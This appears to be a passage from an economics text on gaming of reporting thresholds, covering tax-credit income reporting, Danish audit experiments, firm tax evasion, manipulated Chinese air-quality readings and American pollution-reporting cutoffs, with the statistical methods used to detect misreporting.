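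Parents whose child was born just before New Year were more likely to report self-employment income than those whose child was born just after. The gap grew from about 0.5 percentage points in 2000 to 1.5 points in 2014. Among parents with wages low enough to gain from reporting more income, the gap grew from 1 point to more than 5. The wages employers reported for the same parents did not jump at New Year, which also suggests that parents were not timing births to suit their earnings.

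Only a small minority of the extra reports put the parent at a kink. A parent can gain by adding 2,000 dollars of side income even if that leaves them well short of the maximum credit, and they may worry that reporting income exactly at the kink would look suspicious. Counting the people at the kink therefore misses most of those who changed their reports because of the credit.

Garin and colleagues estimate that changes in reporting account for as much as 59 per cent of the growth in self-employment rates in the tax data. Their comparison of births around New Year explains less than half of the growth on its own. The higher figure assumes that, without the tax credit, parents would have reported self-employment as often as childless people with similar wages and characteristics. That assumption is harder to check than the New Year comparison.

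A changed report can also be a more accurate one. About a third of Americans say they have some informal income, and the credit may give a parent who used to leave babysitting money off the tax return a reason to declare it. The New Year comparison shows that the parents did not work more, but only an audit could show whether the income they added was real.

### The Danish audits

For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) worked with the Danish tax authority, SKAT, on a large audit experiment. SKAT drew a sample of 25,020 employees (including pensioners and unemployed people) and 17,764 self-employed people, and randomly chose half of them for an audit of the returns they filed in 2007 for their 2006 income. It did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have triggered an audit. Auditors checked every item on each selected return, which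 took 21 per cent of SKAT's audit resources that year. The taxpayers did not know about the audits when they filed, and SKAT never told them that they were part of a study.

Danish taxpayers receive a return that SKAT has already filled in with figures from employers, banks and other third parties. They can change it until 1 May. The researchers had the third parties' figures, the return as filed and the return as corrected by the auditors, so they could see which lines people had understated.

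The auditors found that people had failed to report about 1.8 per cent of net income. The rate was about 0.3 per cent for income that third parties also reported and 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Self-reported income accounted for 5 per cent of the total and 87 per cent of the detected evasion.

The 37 per cent is a share of a small net figure. The average filer's self-reported income came to about 20,100 kroner of receipts minus 10,000 kroner of losses and deductions. The auditors added 3,719 kroner, which is 37 per cent of the difference. Measured against receipts alone, people had hidden about 16 per cent. Both rates are minimum estimates, because the auditors surely missed some evasion, especially in cash trades that leave no records.

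Kleven and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which people are more likely to get caught the more they hide. A taxpayer gains by hiding another krone as long as

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) < 1

Here p is the chance of detection, θ is the penalty as a share of the unpaid tax, and ε is the percentage by which p rises when hidden income rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the chance of detection is 5 per cent and the penalty is half the unpaid tax. If hiding more income did not raise the chance of detection, ε would be zero, the left-hand side would be 0.075 and the taxpayer would hide everything. The taxpayer would stop hiding more only if ε were above 12.

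Third-party reports can make ε that large. Someone with 300,000 kroner in wages and 10,000 from odd jobs can leave out the odd-job income at little risk. If they leave out slightly more, the declared total falls below the employer's figure and SKAT's computers flag the mismatch. Most people have little income that third parties don't report to SKAT, so the model predicts little evasion overall even with few audits and low fines.

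### Before and after the audit

The researchers compared the bunching of reported incomes at two large kinks in the Danish tax system before and after auditors corrected the reports. The top rate of income tax began at 318,700 kroner, about 61,000 dollars, where the marginal rate rose from 49 to 62 per cent (the paper's tables give the lower rate as 47 per cent). The kink for income from shares was at 88,600 kroner for a married couple, where the rate rose from 28 to 43 per cent.

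| | Taxable income of the self-employed | Income from shares |
|---|---|---|
| Filers within 40,000 kroner of the kink, as filed | 1,919 | 486 |
| Of these, within 1,500 kroner of the kink | 367 (19.1%) | 191 (39.3%) |
| Filers within 40,000 kroner of the kink, after audit | 1,942 | 519 |
| Of these, within 1,500 kroner of the kink | 275 (14.2%) | 189 (36.4%) |
| Elasticity as filed | 0.16 | 2.24 |
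| Elasticity after audit | 0.10 | 2.00 |

If the self-employed had been spread evenly around the income tax kink, about 4 per cent would have been within 1,500 kroner of it. The excess near the kink was therefore about 15 percentage points before the audits and 10 afterwards. The auditors' corrections removed about a third of it. For income from shares, the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

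The paper's text gives slightly different elasticities for the self-employed, 0.14 in total, of which evasion makes up 0.05. Above the kink, a person keeps 38 kroner of each extra 100 instead of 51, about a quarter less. With an elasticity of 0.05, this leads people to hide about another 1.3 per cent of their income, or some 4,000 kroner. The total response is nearly three times as large.

The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, concludes that the vast majority of the people who bunched did not evade taxes. That fits the figures for shares very well but seems a little strong for the self-employed, since the auditors' corrections reduced the number of them at the kink by a quarter. The journal version, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), concludes more cautiously that tax rates have a smaller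 effect on evasion than on legal avoidance and real behaviour.

The formula above does not contain the tax rate, which suggests why evaders had little reason to gather at these kinks. When the rate rises from 49 to 62 per cent, hiding a krone saves more tax, but a penalty based on the unpaid tax rises in the same proportion. Someone who can hide income safely therefore wants to hide it on both sides of the kink, and someone who cannot is no safer just above it. The tax rate matters again if lying has costs that do not depend on the tax at stake, such as keeping a second set of books, which may be why the measured effect is above zero. The American credit differs because reporting a false extra dollar brings money in below the kink but costs money above it.

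SKAT's inspectors believed that the bunching in share income came almost entirely from dividends of unlisted companies. The owner of a small private company decides how much dividend to pay, and can pay out 88,600 kroner this year to reach the kink and leave the rest in the company. This is lawful, so an audit finds nothing wrong with the return.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the auditors missed some misreporting. The American tax authority used to multiply the evasion its auditors found by 3.28 to allow for what they missed, a factor based on a survey of taxpayers in 1976. Multiplying the 5 points that disappeared from the self-employed pile by 3.28 gives about 16, more than the whole excess. The factor is a rough estimate for amounts of money, not numbers of people, and Danish auditors had third-party figures that the American ones lacked. Still, the audits alone cannot show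 that most of the self-employed at the kink reported honestly. The evidence from share income is safer, since some of that pile would remain after the same multiplication.

### Moving income between years

Other Danish evidence supports the view that the reports are honest. Self-employed people in Denmark can leave profits in their business, pay a lower provisional tax on them and pay the personal tax only when they take the money out. In *Tax bunching, income shifting and self-employment* (2013), Daniel le Maire and Bertel Schjerning studied how people used this option.

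Suppose a carpenter earns 360,000 kroner in a good year and 260,000 in the next. If she leaves 41,300 kroner in the business in the good year, she reports 318,700, which is exactly at the kink. She takes the money out a year later and reports 301,300. None of her income is now above the kink, which saves her 13 per cent of 41,300 kroner, or about 5,400. Her work and her total income over the two years are unchanged, and both returns are accurate. A researcher who saw only the first return would think she had cut her income by more than a tenth in response to the tax.

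Le Maire and Schjerning extended Saez's formula to account for people moving income between years. They found that more than half of the bunching among the Danish self-employed came from this shifting. After removing it, they estimated an elasticity between 0.14 and 0.20. Without the correction, the self-employed would have looked highly sensitive to tax rates.

Their figure and the audit result come from different samples, so we cannot simply add them. But if more than half of the pile is lawful shifting, undetected evasion cannot account for most of it, and the crude multiplication above must overstate evasion. People actually working less would then explain little of the pile. This fits Slemrod's ranking, in which timing responds most and real activity least.

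### Firms under closer watch

Some thresholds change how closely the tax authority monitors a taxpayer rather than the tax rate. In Spain, a special unit monitors firms that report more than about 6 million euros of revenue a year. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez, in *Under the Radar* (2018), found that firms bunched just below that line. This may be a sign that some firms had something to hide, since honest firms have little to fear from the unit, although inspections take up their time too.

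The bunching was stronger in industries whose sales leave more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue that a paper trail does little to prevent misreporting unless officials check it. If a factory sells parts to other businesses, its customers record the purchases, and an official with enough time can match the two sets of accounts. The factory therefore has much to lose by crossing the threshold into closer monitoring. A bar that sells drinks for cash leaves few records to match, so extra officials would learn little more about it.

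Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also compared firms' reported costs on either side of the threshold. Hidden sales alone would make both materials and payroll look too large for the reported revenue. Firms just below the threshold reported unusually high spending on materials, but their payrolls were unusually low. This pattern fits firms that exaggerate their purchases, which reduces both profit tax and value-added tax, and pay some of their staff off the books. It fits a real cut in output less well, although a firm that buys parts instead of making them would also have high materials costs and low payroll.

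### A pile of more honest reports

Under Pakistan's minimum tax, a company owes either a share of its profits or a much smaller share of its turnover, whichever is higher. Companies clustered around the reported profit margin at which the two taxes are equal, and the cluster moved whenever the government changed that threshold. Michael Best, Anne Brockmeyer and colleagues, in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (2015), used this clustering to measure how much companies exaggerate their costs.

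At the kink between a 35 per cent profit tax and a 0.5 per cent turnover tax, the incentive to overstate costs changes far more than the incentive to produce. A false invoice for 100 rupees saves a company 35 rupees under the profit tax but nothing under the turnover tax, which ignores costs. The incentive to produce barely changes, because a company that spends 100 rupees to make goods worth 100 rupees owes nothing on them under the profit tax and half a rupee under the turnover tax. A large cluster of companies at the kink therefore has to come mainly from how they report their costs.

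Under the profit tax alone, a company with 100 million rupees of turnover and 5 million of true profit might pad its costs until it reported a profit of 500,000 rupees. Under the minimum tax, it gains nothing by reporting less than about 1.43 million, because it owes at least 500,000 rupees in tax whatever it claims. If padding involves any trouble or risk, the company now reports about 1.43 million, which is still false but closer to its true profit. Such companies reach the kink from below, as many of the students in Venice did.

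Best and colleagues estimated that turnover taxes reduce evasion by up to 60 to 70 per cent of corporate income. Their method treats all padding of costs alike, though some of it may be lawful, such as bringing forward a repair bill. Tax returns alone don't show which costs were padded this way and which were padded with forged invoices.

To limit false reports, Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' tax returns with information from other sources and wrote to those whose reported revenue looked too low. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that companies then raised their reported revenue, and that those told the authority's estimate tended to match it. But the companies also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, a company that reported another 100,000 dollars of revenue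 would therefore owe only about 1,000 dollars more in tax, instead of 25,000.

Some of the added costs may have been real, since a company that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them. True costs seem less likely to have offset the added revenue so closely in so many companies. The third-party figures helped the authority check revenue, but it had not checked costs, which also determine profit.

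### Why the mix differs

Taxpayers lie mostly about figures that nobody else reports. The Danish audits allow an unusually clean comparison because some self-employed people have clients who report payments to SKAT. Self-employed Danes understated the income that clients had reported by 0.9 per cent and the rest of their self-employment income by 11.6 per cent. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, but those differences did not lead them to hide much of the income that SKAT could already see.

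Employers often withhold tax from wages, so withholding, rather than third-party reporting, could be keeping people honest. Kleven and colleagues found that people understated third-party-reported income by 0.2 per cent where the payer also withheld tax and by 2.1 per cent where it did not. Withholding may help, but even without it the rate was far below the 16 per cent for self-reported receipts. The comparison is not an experiment, because SKAT did not decide at random which kinds of income third parties report, and the kinds may differ in other ways.

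Third-party reports are less reliable when the third party has a reason to collude with the taxpayer. Among otherwise similar Danes, those who worked in firms with fewer than ten employees were 3 percentage points more likely to need a correction after the audit. Kleven and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which large employers cannot sustain collusion, because they need accurate business records and too many people see them. Small firms that pay in cash can sustain it more easily.

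Many people who can lawfully move income between years will do that before they misreport it. The elasticity for Danish share income was about 14 times that for self-employment income, although the same authority audited both and the tax rate jumped by about the same amount. A regulator who finds a large, tight cluster at a threshold should therefore check whether the reporting party controls when the quantity arises, as with a private company's dividends. If so, the cluster may be entirely lawful.

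Stricter enforcement makes people less likely to misreport income they could still hide. In the year after SKAT, the Danish tax authority, audited half of a sample of taxpayers, that half raised their reported net income by 2,554 kroner more than the other half did, and 2,322 kroner of that was self-reported income. Their third-party-reported income did not change significantly. SKAT also wrote to randomly chosen employees before they filed their 2007 returns, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half of their group. Among employees who received no letter, 13.4 per cent changed their pre-filled return. The letters raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, almost entirely through changes that increased taxable income, and the threat of a certain audit had about twice the effect of the threat of a 50 per cent chance. SKAT could not include the self-employed,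 who had the most to hide, in this part of the experiment.

Personal characteristics seem to matter much less than people's income and how it is reported. In the Danish audits, women and church members were somewhat less likely to need corrections. But gender, age, marriage, church membership, location, home ownership, firm size and industry together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in who needed one. Whether people had self-reported income, how much they had and whether SKAT's computer had flagged the return explained about 17 per cent.

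## Air-quality readings at official targets

In the 2000s, Chinese city officials collected the air-quality readings that the central government used to judge them, just as self-employed people report their own income to the tax authority. But satellites, foreign embassies and anyone with an instrument can also measure the air, so researchers can compare the official readings with independent measurements, which they rarely have for income.

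### The index and the blue sky day

In June 2000, China's environment ministry began to publish a daily air pollution index for large cities. Each city measured sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10, which means airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. It averaged each pollutant over 24 hours and across its monitoring stations, converted each average into a score from 0 to 500, and reported the highest score. For PM10 between 50 and 350 micrograms per cubic metre of air, the conversion is

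index = 100 + (PM10 − 150) / 2

A PM10 level of 150 gives an index of 100, and a level of 220 gives 135. PM10 was usually the pollutant with the highest score.

A day counted as a "blue sky day" if its index was 100 or less, regardless of how the sky looked. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) mentions a Beijing resident who photographed the sky every day in 2009 and counted 180 blue days, against an official total of 285.

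Cities could apply for the title of "national environmental protection model city". From 2003, a city needed at least 292 blue sky days a year (80 per cent) to win, along with good results on water, waste, economic growth and other measures. The blue sky requirement rose to 311 days (85 per cent) in 2007. The ministry was supposed to re-examine winners every three years, but Chen and colleagues knew of no city that had lost the title.

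Officials also faced a yearly assessment. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, explain that from 2006 to 2010 a city scored nothing for air quality if fewer than 30 per cent of its days were blue sky days and 20 points if more than 85 per cent were. Between those limits, the score rose by about a tenth of a point for each extra blue sky day. This created a small notch every day, because a day counted in full at an index of 100 but not at all at 101.

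### Counting days on either side of 100

Steven Andrews, a consultant, brought the problem to public attention in 2008 with an analysis of Beijing's air-quality figures. According to *problems with the "blue sky day" metric* (2008), a blog post that quotes his abstract, he attributed the city's reported improvement between 2002 and 2006–2007 to daily PM10 figures shifting from just above the standard to just below it, and to the city moving some monitoring to cleaner areas. Beijing officials denied his claims, Time reported.

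His method was to count days. An index of 96 to 100 should be about as common as one of 101 to 105, or slightly more common, because bad days get rarer as pollution rises. Andrews, in *Seeing Through the Smog*, extended the count to every city that published an index:

| City | Early year: days at 96–100 and 101–105 | Later year: days at 96–100 and 101–105 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 12 and 12 (2001) | 57 and 5 (2007) |
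| Chongqing | 24 and 28 (2001) | 56 and 1 (2003) |
| Xi'an | 21 and 20 (2000) | 48 and 0 (2007) |

These are among the most lopsided of several hundred combinations of city and year, so they show how far the practice went in some places but not how common it was. Even among that many combinations, chance can't explain 48 days against none.

Moving monitoring stations can improve the figures without anyone altering a reading. Andrews found that in 2006 Beijing dropped two stations in heavy-traffic areas and added three away from traffic. In 2008 it added three more outside the sixth ring road, far from the centre. The two traffic stations had recorded nitrogen oxide levels twice as high as the others. In Dialogue Earth's *Battle of the blue skies*, a Beijing official denies that the city stopped using its two most polluted stations. Andrews replies that official archives show the city used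 the same seven stations from 1998 to 2005.

When Andrews recalculated Beijing's index from the old set of stations, the cluster at 100 disappeared, which suggests that the choice of stations produced much of it. But the 2007 figures from individual stations included 191 readings equivalent to an index of exactly 100 and none at 101, so somebody probably adjusted readings too.

### Thirty-seven cities and two independent measures

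Chen and colleagues applied McCrary's density test to 126,688 daily reports from 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. An index of 99 appeared 1,367 times, 100 appeared 1,005 times and 101 only 509 times. The relative heights below are calculated from their estimates.

| Reports | Height just above 100, as a share of the height just below |
|---|---|
| All cities, 2000–2009 | 46% |
| 2000–2002 | 66% |
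| 2003–2006 | 38% |
| 2007–2009 | 41% |
| Model cities, from the year before their award | 21% |
| All other reports | 59% |

The drop at 100 grew after the 80 per cent rule began in 2003, which fits the idea that officials were trying to win the award. But the award can't fully explain the drop, which already existed before 2003. In model cities, it was also as large after they won the award, when they had little left to win, as it was before.

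The researchers therefore looked at the last quarter of each year, when a city knows how many blue sky days it still needs. They measured pressure as the share of the remaining days that had to be blue for the city to reach its target. In the year of its award, a city that needed 60 per cent of the remaining days to be blue was 6.2 percentage points more likely to report PM10 just below the cutoff than one that needed 10 per cent, and 3.0 points less likely to report it just above. Normally, about 5.9 per cent of reports were just below the cutoff and 2.3 per cent just above. A frequency of 2.3 per cent cannot fall by 3 points, so the straight-line model overstates at least one of these effects, but both are in the direction that gaming would produce.

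Chen and colleagues think cities could not have cleaned their air to just below the threshold, because weather alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in PM10 and the index averages many stations and hours. They also checked visibility, which weather observers judge by eye, and aerosol optical depth, a satellite measure of how much sunlight the particles in a column of air block. Officials had no reason to alter either measure. Aerosol optical depth showed no unusual jump when the index was near 100. Visibility was less useful for this test because observers favour multiples of five kilometres.

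Chen and colleagues also expected the reported index to follow visibility and the satellite data less closely near 100, where any false numbers would be, but it followed them just as closely there as elsewhere. This weakens the case for large, haphazard falsification, but it doesn't rule out small adjustments. An official who subtracts five points from every day between 101 and 105 keeps those days in the right order, and the satellite comparison is too rough to detect a change of that size. They conclude that officials may have manipulated the count of blue sky days, but that the index still contained real information about pollution.

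None of the measures improved significantly around the time a city won its award, after adjustment for weather and for changes that affected all cities. The award may have done little to reduce pollution, or all cities may have improved at about the same rate.

### Half the cities, on clear and windless days

Ghanem and Zhang had better data because they obtained the confidential daily concentrations behind the index for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. Concentrations matter because the distribution of the index can jump at 100 without any cheating. For sulphur dioxide, one index point covers 2 micrograms per cubic metre just below 100 and 6.5 just above. A histogram of honestly reported index values would therefore be about three times as high just above 100 as just below, which could hide an excess of readings just below. For PM10, a point covers 2 micrograms on both sides, so honest reporting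 should produce no jump.

The density test flagged 61 cities, or 55 per cent, for PM10. With a 5 per cent error rate, it would flag about six by chance. It flagged Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, but not Shanghai. For sulphur dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue, it flagged 23 per cent of cities. It flagged almost none at made-up cutoffs.

Some cities closed factories or restricted driving to reach their yearly target, which Ghanem and Zhang do not count as manipulation because the air did get cleaner. They argue that such measures produce a hump below the cutoff of 150 but no sudden drop at the cutoff. If a city closes enough factories to bring a typical bad day down to 140, wind and rain still push some of those days to 130 and others to 155, so the histogram stays smooth at 150. The test can therefore separate crude falsification from real cuts in pollution, as long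 as nobody can control the day's average to within a few micrograms. It does not detect a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading.

To find out when the false reports occurred, the study matched each city with its nearest neighbour in the same province, which gave 13 usable pairs, and compared their reported indices on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rain. If both cities reported honestly, the indices should have had the same distribution. Most of the differences appeared on days with high visibility and little wind. On a clear day, residents cannot easily tell 105 from 98, and without wind the pollution does not blow away.

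Comparing neighbouring cities provides weaker evidence than the density test. A coastal city's air may differ naturally from its inland neighbour's on calm days, and the comparison does not show which of the two cities misreported. In three pairs, the density test had flagged one city but the matching found no sign of misreporting.

### Estimating how many days were false

A density test can show that a city probably cheated but not how often. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye?*, used censored maximum likelihood to estimate the number of false blue sky days in 111 cities. They assumed that officials altered readings only on days above the cutoff, always reported a value at or below it, and did so only when the true and reported PM10 were both between 135 and 180 micrograms.

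Under those assumptions, changing a 160 to a 145 leaves the number of days in the 135–180 window unchanged. The researchers therefore ignored where days fell inside the window and kept only their total, which is what "censored" means here. Outside the window they used the exact readings. They then chose, from a flexible family of curves that fits pollution data well, the curve that made this combination most likely. The curve gives G, the share of days that should have been at or below 150. If F is the share that the city reported there, then

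share of blue sky days that are false = (F − G) / F

For example, if a city reports 300 blue sky days in a year and the curve predicts 290, ten of the reported days, or 3.3 per cent, are false.

On average, 3.1 per cent of blue sky days were false, about 8.5 days a year. These would have added less than one point out of 20 in the yearly assessment. Cities whose Communist Party secretary had attended an elite university had about 2.4 more false days a year, possibly because those secretaries had better prospects of promotion. This is a correlation, and it was the only one that the statistical selection picked out among 48 characteristics of party secretaries and mayors.

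The estimate of 8.5 days could be too high or too low. A factory closure that lowered a day's reading from 160 to 145 would count as false, because the method cannot distinguish a real reduction from a misreported one. A false report that lowered a reading from 220 to 140 would violate the method's assumptions and might be counted as honest. As Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate also leaves out favourable station sites and measures to clean the air around existing stations.

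### When the readings went straight to Beijing

China's switch to automatic reporting allows a comparison that isn't limited to readings near the cutoff. Cities had previously collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) describes how, between 2012 and 2014, stations began to send hourly readings to the central government and the public in real time, and software began to flag stations whose readings differed from those of neighbouring stations. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same.

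Under the old system, officials could easily lower a figure without inventing one. A city needed only 12 valid hours to calculate a day's PM10, so they could discard hours with high readings and blame faulty equipment. Suppose PM10 is 120 for 18 hours and 300 for the other six. The true average is 165, an index of 107 or 108. Without the six worst hours, the average is 120 and the index is 85. The day then counts as a blue sky day, and its index is so far below the cutoff that a density test there would miss it. The new rules required 20 valid hours.

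Greenstone and colleagues studied 654 stations in 123 cities that had data from before and after the switch. Each city switched on a known date, so they fitted separate trends to the days before and after it and measured the gap between the trends on that date. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after the switch, and stayed higher for at least a year. Readings from satellites and American consulates did not jump, so the air had not suddenly become worse.

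The researchers considered whether cities had chosen a clean season for the switch to hide past manipulation, but cities that waited for the official deadline had an even larger jump of 57 micrograms. The higher standard for valid hours did not produce the jump by itself. Stricter quality checks could also have raised honest readings, but readings for other pollutants should then have risen too. Nitrogen dioxide rose by 6 per cent and sulphur dioxide did not rise significantly, while PM10, which determined the index on more than 90 per cent of days, rose by far more. The clusters of readings at the cutoffs also disappeared after the switch.

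Of 74 cities with enough data, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and in 12 the estimated increase was above 75 micrograms. More than a quarter had no increase. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger increases, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities. The two results may not conflict, because a density test measures how certain we can be of a jump at one value, while the increase after the switch measures how much a city had understated its pollution overall.

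The misreporting in earlier data went well beyond 8.5 relabelled days a year. Greenstone and colleagues estimated true PM10 levels before the switch from the relationship between PM10, satellite readings and weather after it. Their corrected average was 24.4 micrograms, or 29 per cent, above the reported one. The exact size is uncertain because the correction is smaller than the jump on the day of the switch and assumes that the relationship had not changed. Even so, comparisons between cities based on the old figures would have made the poorer and dirtier ones look cleaner than they were.

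Residents seem to have noticed, as online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after the switch and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent. The publicity about pollution that accompanied the new system may have caused part of the increase.

### Altering the air around the monitor

Officials who could no longer edit the readings could still alter the air that reached the instruments. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an got into a monitoring station and stuffed cotton yarn into its sampling inlet. A court convicted seven people the following year. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, people acting for the head of the environmental bureau blocked inlets and sprayed equipment with water at six stations, about a hundred times in all between April 2017 and March 2018. A court convicted 16 people, including the bureau chief.

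In January 2018, photographs from Shizuishan, in the northern region of Ningxia, showed an environmental bureau's building coated in ice after a mist cannon sprayed it in freezing weather. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that the typical methods before automation were selective reporting and plain misreporting. The researchers thought spraying might be less common in routine reporting than the press coverage suggested.

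Officials can also put pressure on polluters near a station. Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng, in *Informed Enforcement* (2024), found that after China installed its real-time monitors, local officials took more enforcement action against nearby firms, especially where the officials had performance targets. Pollution fell as a result. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang, in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), compared polluting factories just upstream of river water-quality stations with factories just downstream, whose waste the stations cannot detect. The upstream factories emitted far less but were much less productive, which suggests that officials enforced the rules harder where the results would show.

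| Action | Who breathes cleaner air |
|---|---|
| Blocking the inlet | Nobody |
| Moving the station to a cleaner district | Nobody |
| Spraying water at the inlet | At most, people within a few metres |
| Washing dusty roads near the station | People on those streets, for a few hours |
| Stricter control of factories near the station | People nearby, and the whole city unless production moves elsewhere |
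| Closing factories across the city for a few days | Everyone in the city, until the factories reopen |

Researchers cannot tell these rows apart from the monitor's readings alone. Satellite data cover the whole city and can show whether the improvement extends beyond the area around the station, though their resolution is too coarse to show a single street.

### American monitors that run one day in six

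Real reductions can be limited to certain times as well as certain places. Many American particle monitors collect a filter sample only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite readings, which also cover the other five days, to compare the air over these monitors on sampling and non-sampling days.

The particle measure was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Weather and traffic cannot easily explain the gap, because monitoring every sixth day covers each day of the week equally often. The gap occurred mainly in periods of high pollution, when a city was at risk of breaking federal standards, and it disappeared after a monitor closed. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. Zou suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions, for example by asking people to drive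 less.

Nobody falsified a reading in this account, and residents did breathe slightly cleaner air one day in six. The yearly average is still wrong because it treats the monitored days as typical. If ground-level pollution followed the satellite measure, the official average would be about 1.3 per cent too low. That error is small next to the Chinese one, but it could still matter for a city just over the limit.

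### Outside checks and penalties now

Researchers disagree about how far misreporting ended with automation. Stoerk (2015) used Benford's law to test Beijing's official data and readings from the American embassy, which had published its own hourly figures since 2008. The official data fitted the law poorly through 2012 and closely from 2013, while the fit of the embassy data did not change. He concluded that misreporting in Beijing had probably ended.

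Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann, in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (2021), were less convinced. They compared hourly readings from government stations and American diplomatic monitors in five Chinese cities from 2015 to mid-2017, looking for hours when the two departed from their usual relationship. These departures were more frequent than chance would produce, and government stations tended to read too low when pollution was high. Brief tampering during smog would produce this pattern, and a first-digit test could easily miss it. However, the government and American monitors were in different places, so local differences in the air may explain some of the gaps.

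This check has since become harder to repeat. In March 2025, the US State Department stopped publishing air-quality data from its embassies and consulates, citing its budget. Satellite data remain available, but they are best at showing monthly or yearly patterns and would probably miss a few hours of spraying.

China has made tampering harder and the penalties heavier. In 2016 the central government took over the national monitoring stations from local governments and hired contractors to run them. Since 2017, the country's highest court and prosecutors have treated interference with sampling at an official station, if it seriously distorts the data, as the crime of damaging a computer system. The sentence can be up to five years in prison, or longer in especially serious cases. State Council regulations on environmental monitoring, in force since 1 January 2026, also prohibit falsifying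 monitoring data.

These rules deal well enough with tampering such as putting cotton in a monitor's inlet. They are harder to apply to a city that washes the roads near its stations more often than other roads, because washing roads is lawful and prosecutors would have to show that the city meant to distort the reading. The central government could reduce the incentive to do this by adding stations, or by checking some districts with mobile instruments on days the city cannot predict.

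## Toxic-release and greenhouse-gas reports near reporting cutoffs

Two large American pollution-reporting programs use cutoffs to decide whether a plant has to report at all, which leaves a gap in the data below the cutoff. An air monitor, by comparison, gives a reading whether pollution is above or below the target.

### Two schemes and their cutoffs

The older scheme, the Toxics Release Inventory, comes from a law Congress passed in 1986, two years after a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people. American factories, and some mines, power stations and waste sites, must publicly report how much of more than 600 toxic chemicals they release or send elsewhere each year. A site with at least ten full-time employees must report a chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in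 some other way, such as cleaning. Lori Bennear, publishing as Lori Snyder, describes these cutoffs in a paper in EPA's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004).

The cutoff applies to the amount of a chemical a plant uses, while the report gives the amount it releases. The federal form does not ask how much the plant used, so EPA cannot see how close a plant is to the cutoff. The rule also counts each kind of use separately. A plant could process 24,000 pounds of a solvent, clean its machines with another 9,000 pounds and lawfully report nothing. EPA has mostly closed this gap for a few very toxic substances by lowering the cutoff, to 10 pounds for mercury and 100 pounds for lead.

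The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program mostly applies its 25,000-tonne cutoff to emissions. For 2023, 7,544 sites reported their emissions, and 995 suppliers reported the gases that their fuels and chemicals could release in use, according to *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026). Many power plants, refineries and several other kinds of site must report regardless of how much they emit, according to the programme's help desk. For some others, the cutoff applies to the gas they generate, so a landfill that generates 40,000 tonnes and captures half must file a report showing emissions of only 20,000.

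### Half a histogram

In the invented industry, where every plant had to report, the bins around the cutoff held 180, 60, 70 and 90 reports. If only plants at or above 25,000 tonnes had to report, the first of those bins would be empty. A researcher could still fit a curve to the bins above 28,000 tonnes, extend it down to the cutoff and estimate that about 80 plants were missing. But the researcher would have no excess mass to compare with the missing mass, and so could not check whether the curve had the right height or the window the right width. The density test could not be run, since it needs reports on both sides of the cutoff, and Benford's law cannot be applied to reports that were never filed.

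The gap would also be harder to interpret, because plants that cut their emissions, closed, or illegally failed to file would all be missing from the same bins.

Because of the exit rule, some plants below 25,000 tonnes keep filing for a few years, but they are a misleading sample. All of them were once above the cutoff, so a plant that had always stayed at 24,000 tonnes would not appear. Small drops are also more common than large ones, so we would expect many of these plants to be just below the cutoff even if none were trying to stay under it.

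Sites that must report at any size, such as refineries, offer a better comparison because their reports show what the histogram looks like when the cutoff does not matter. If the number of refinery reports changed smoothly across 25,000 tonnes while the number of glassworks reports dropped just above it, the cutoff would be a likely cause. The comparison is rough because refineries and glassworks differ in size and equipment. Landfills would not be suitable, since the cutoff applies to a different quantity from the emissions they report.

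### A clean-up or a missing report

Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent in one year and 6,000 of them evaporate. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and 5,700 evaporate. Its releases have fallen by 5 per cent, but because it no longer has to report them, the inventory shows a drop from 6,000 pounds to zero.

Bennear measured how much this matters with data from Massachusetts, which requires more reporting than the federal government does. Once a plant there has to report any chemical under the federal rule, it must report every listed chemical for which the total amount it manufactures, processes and uses exceeds 10,000 pounds, and state how much it used. A plant that stops reporting a chemical can answer an optional question about why.

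Between 1990 and 1999 there were 3,758 cases in which a plant reported a chemical in one year and not in the next. In 1,271 of them, the plant answered an optional question about the reason. Two-thirds of these plants said that they still used the chemical, but in amounts below the cutoff. Only 19 per cent said that they had not used the chemical that year, had replaced it or had eliminated it. For the plants that did not answer, Bennear predicted the reason from their industry, the year, their past releases and how far above the cutoff their use had been. On this basis, plants were still using the chemical in about 70 per cent of all cases.

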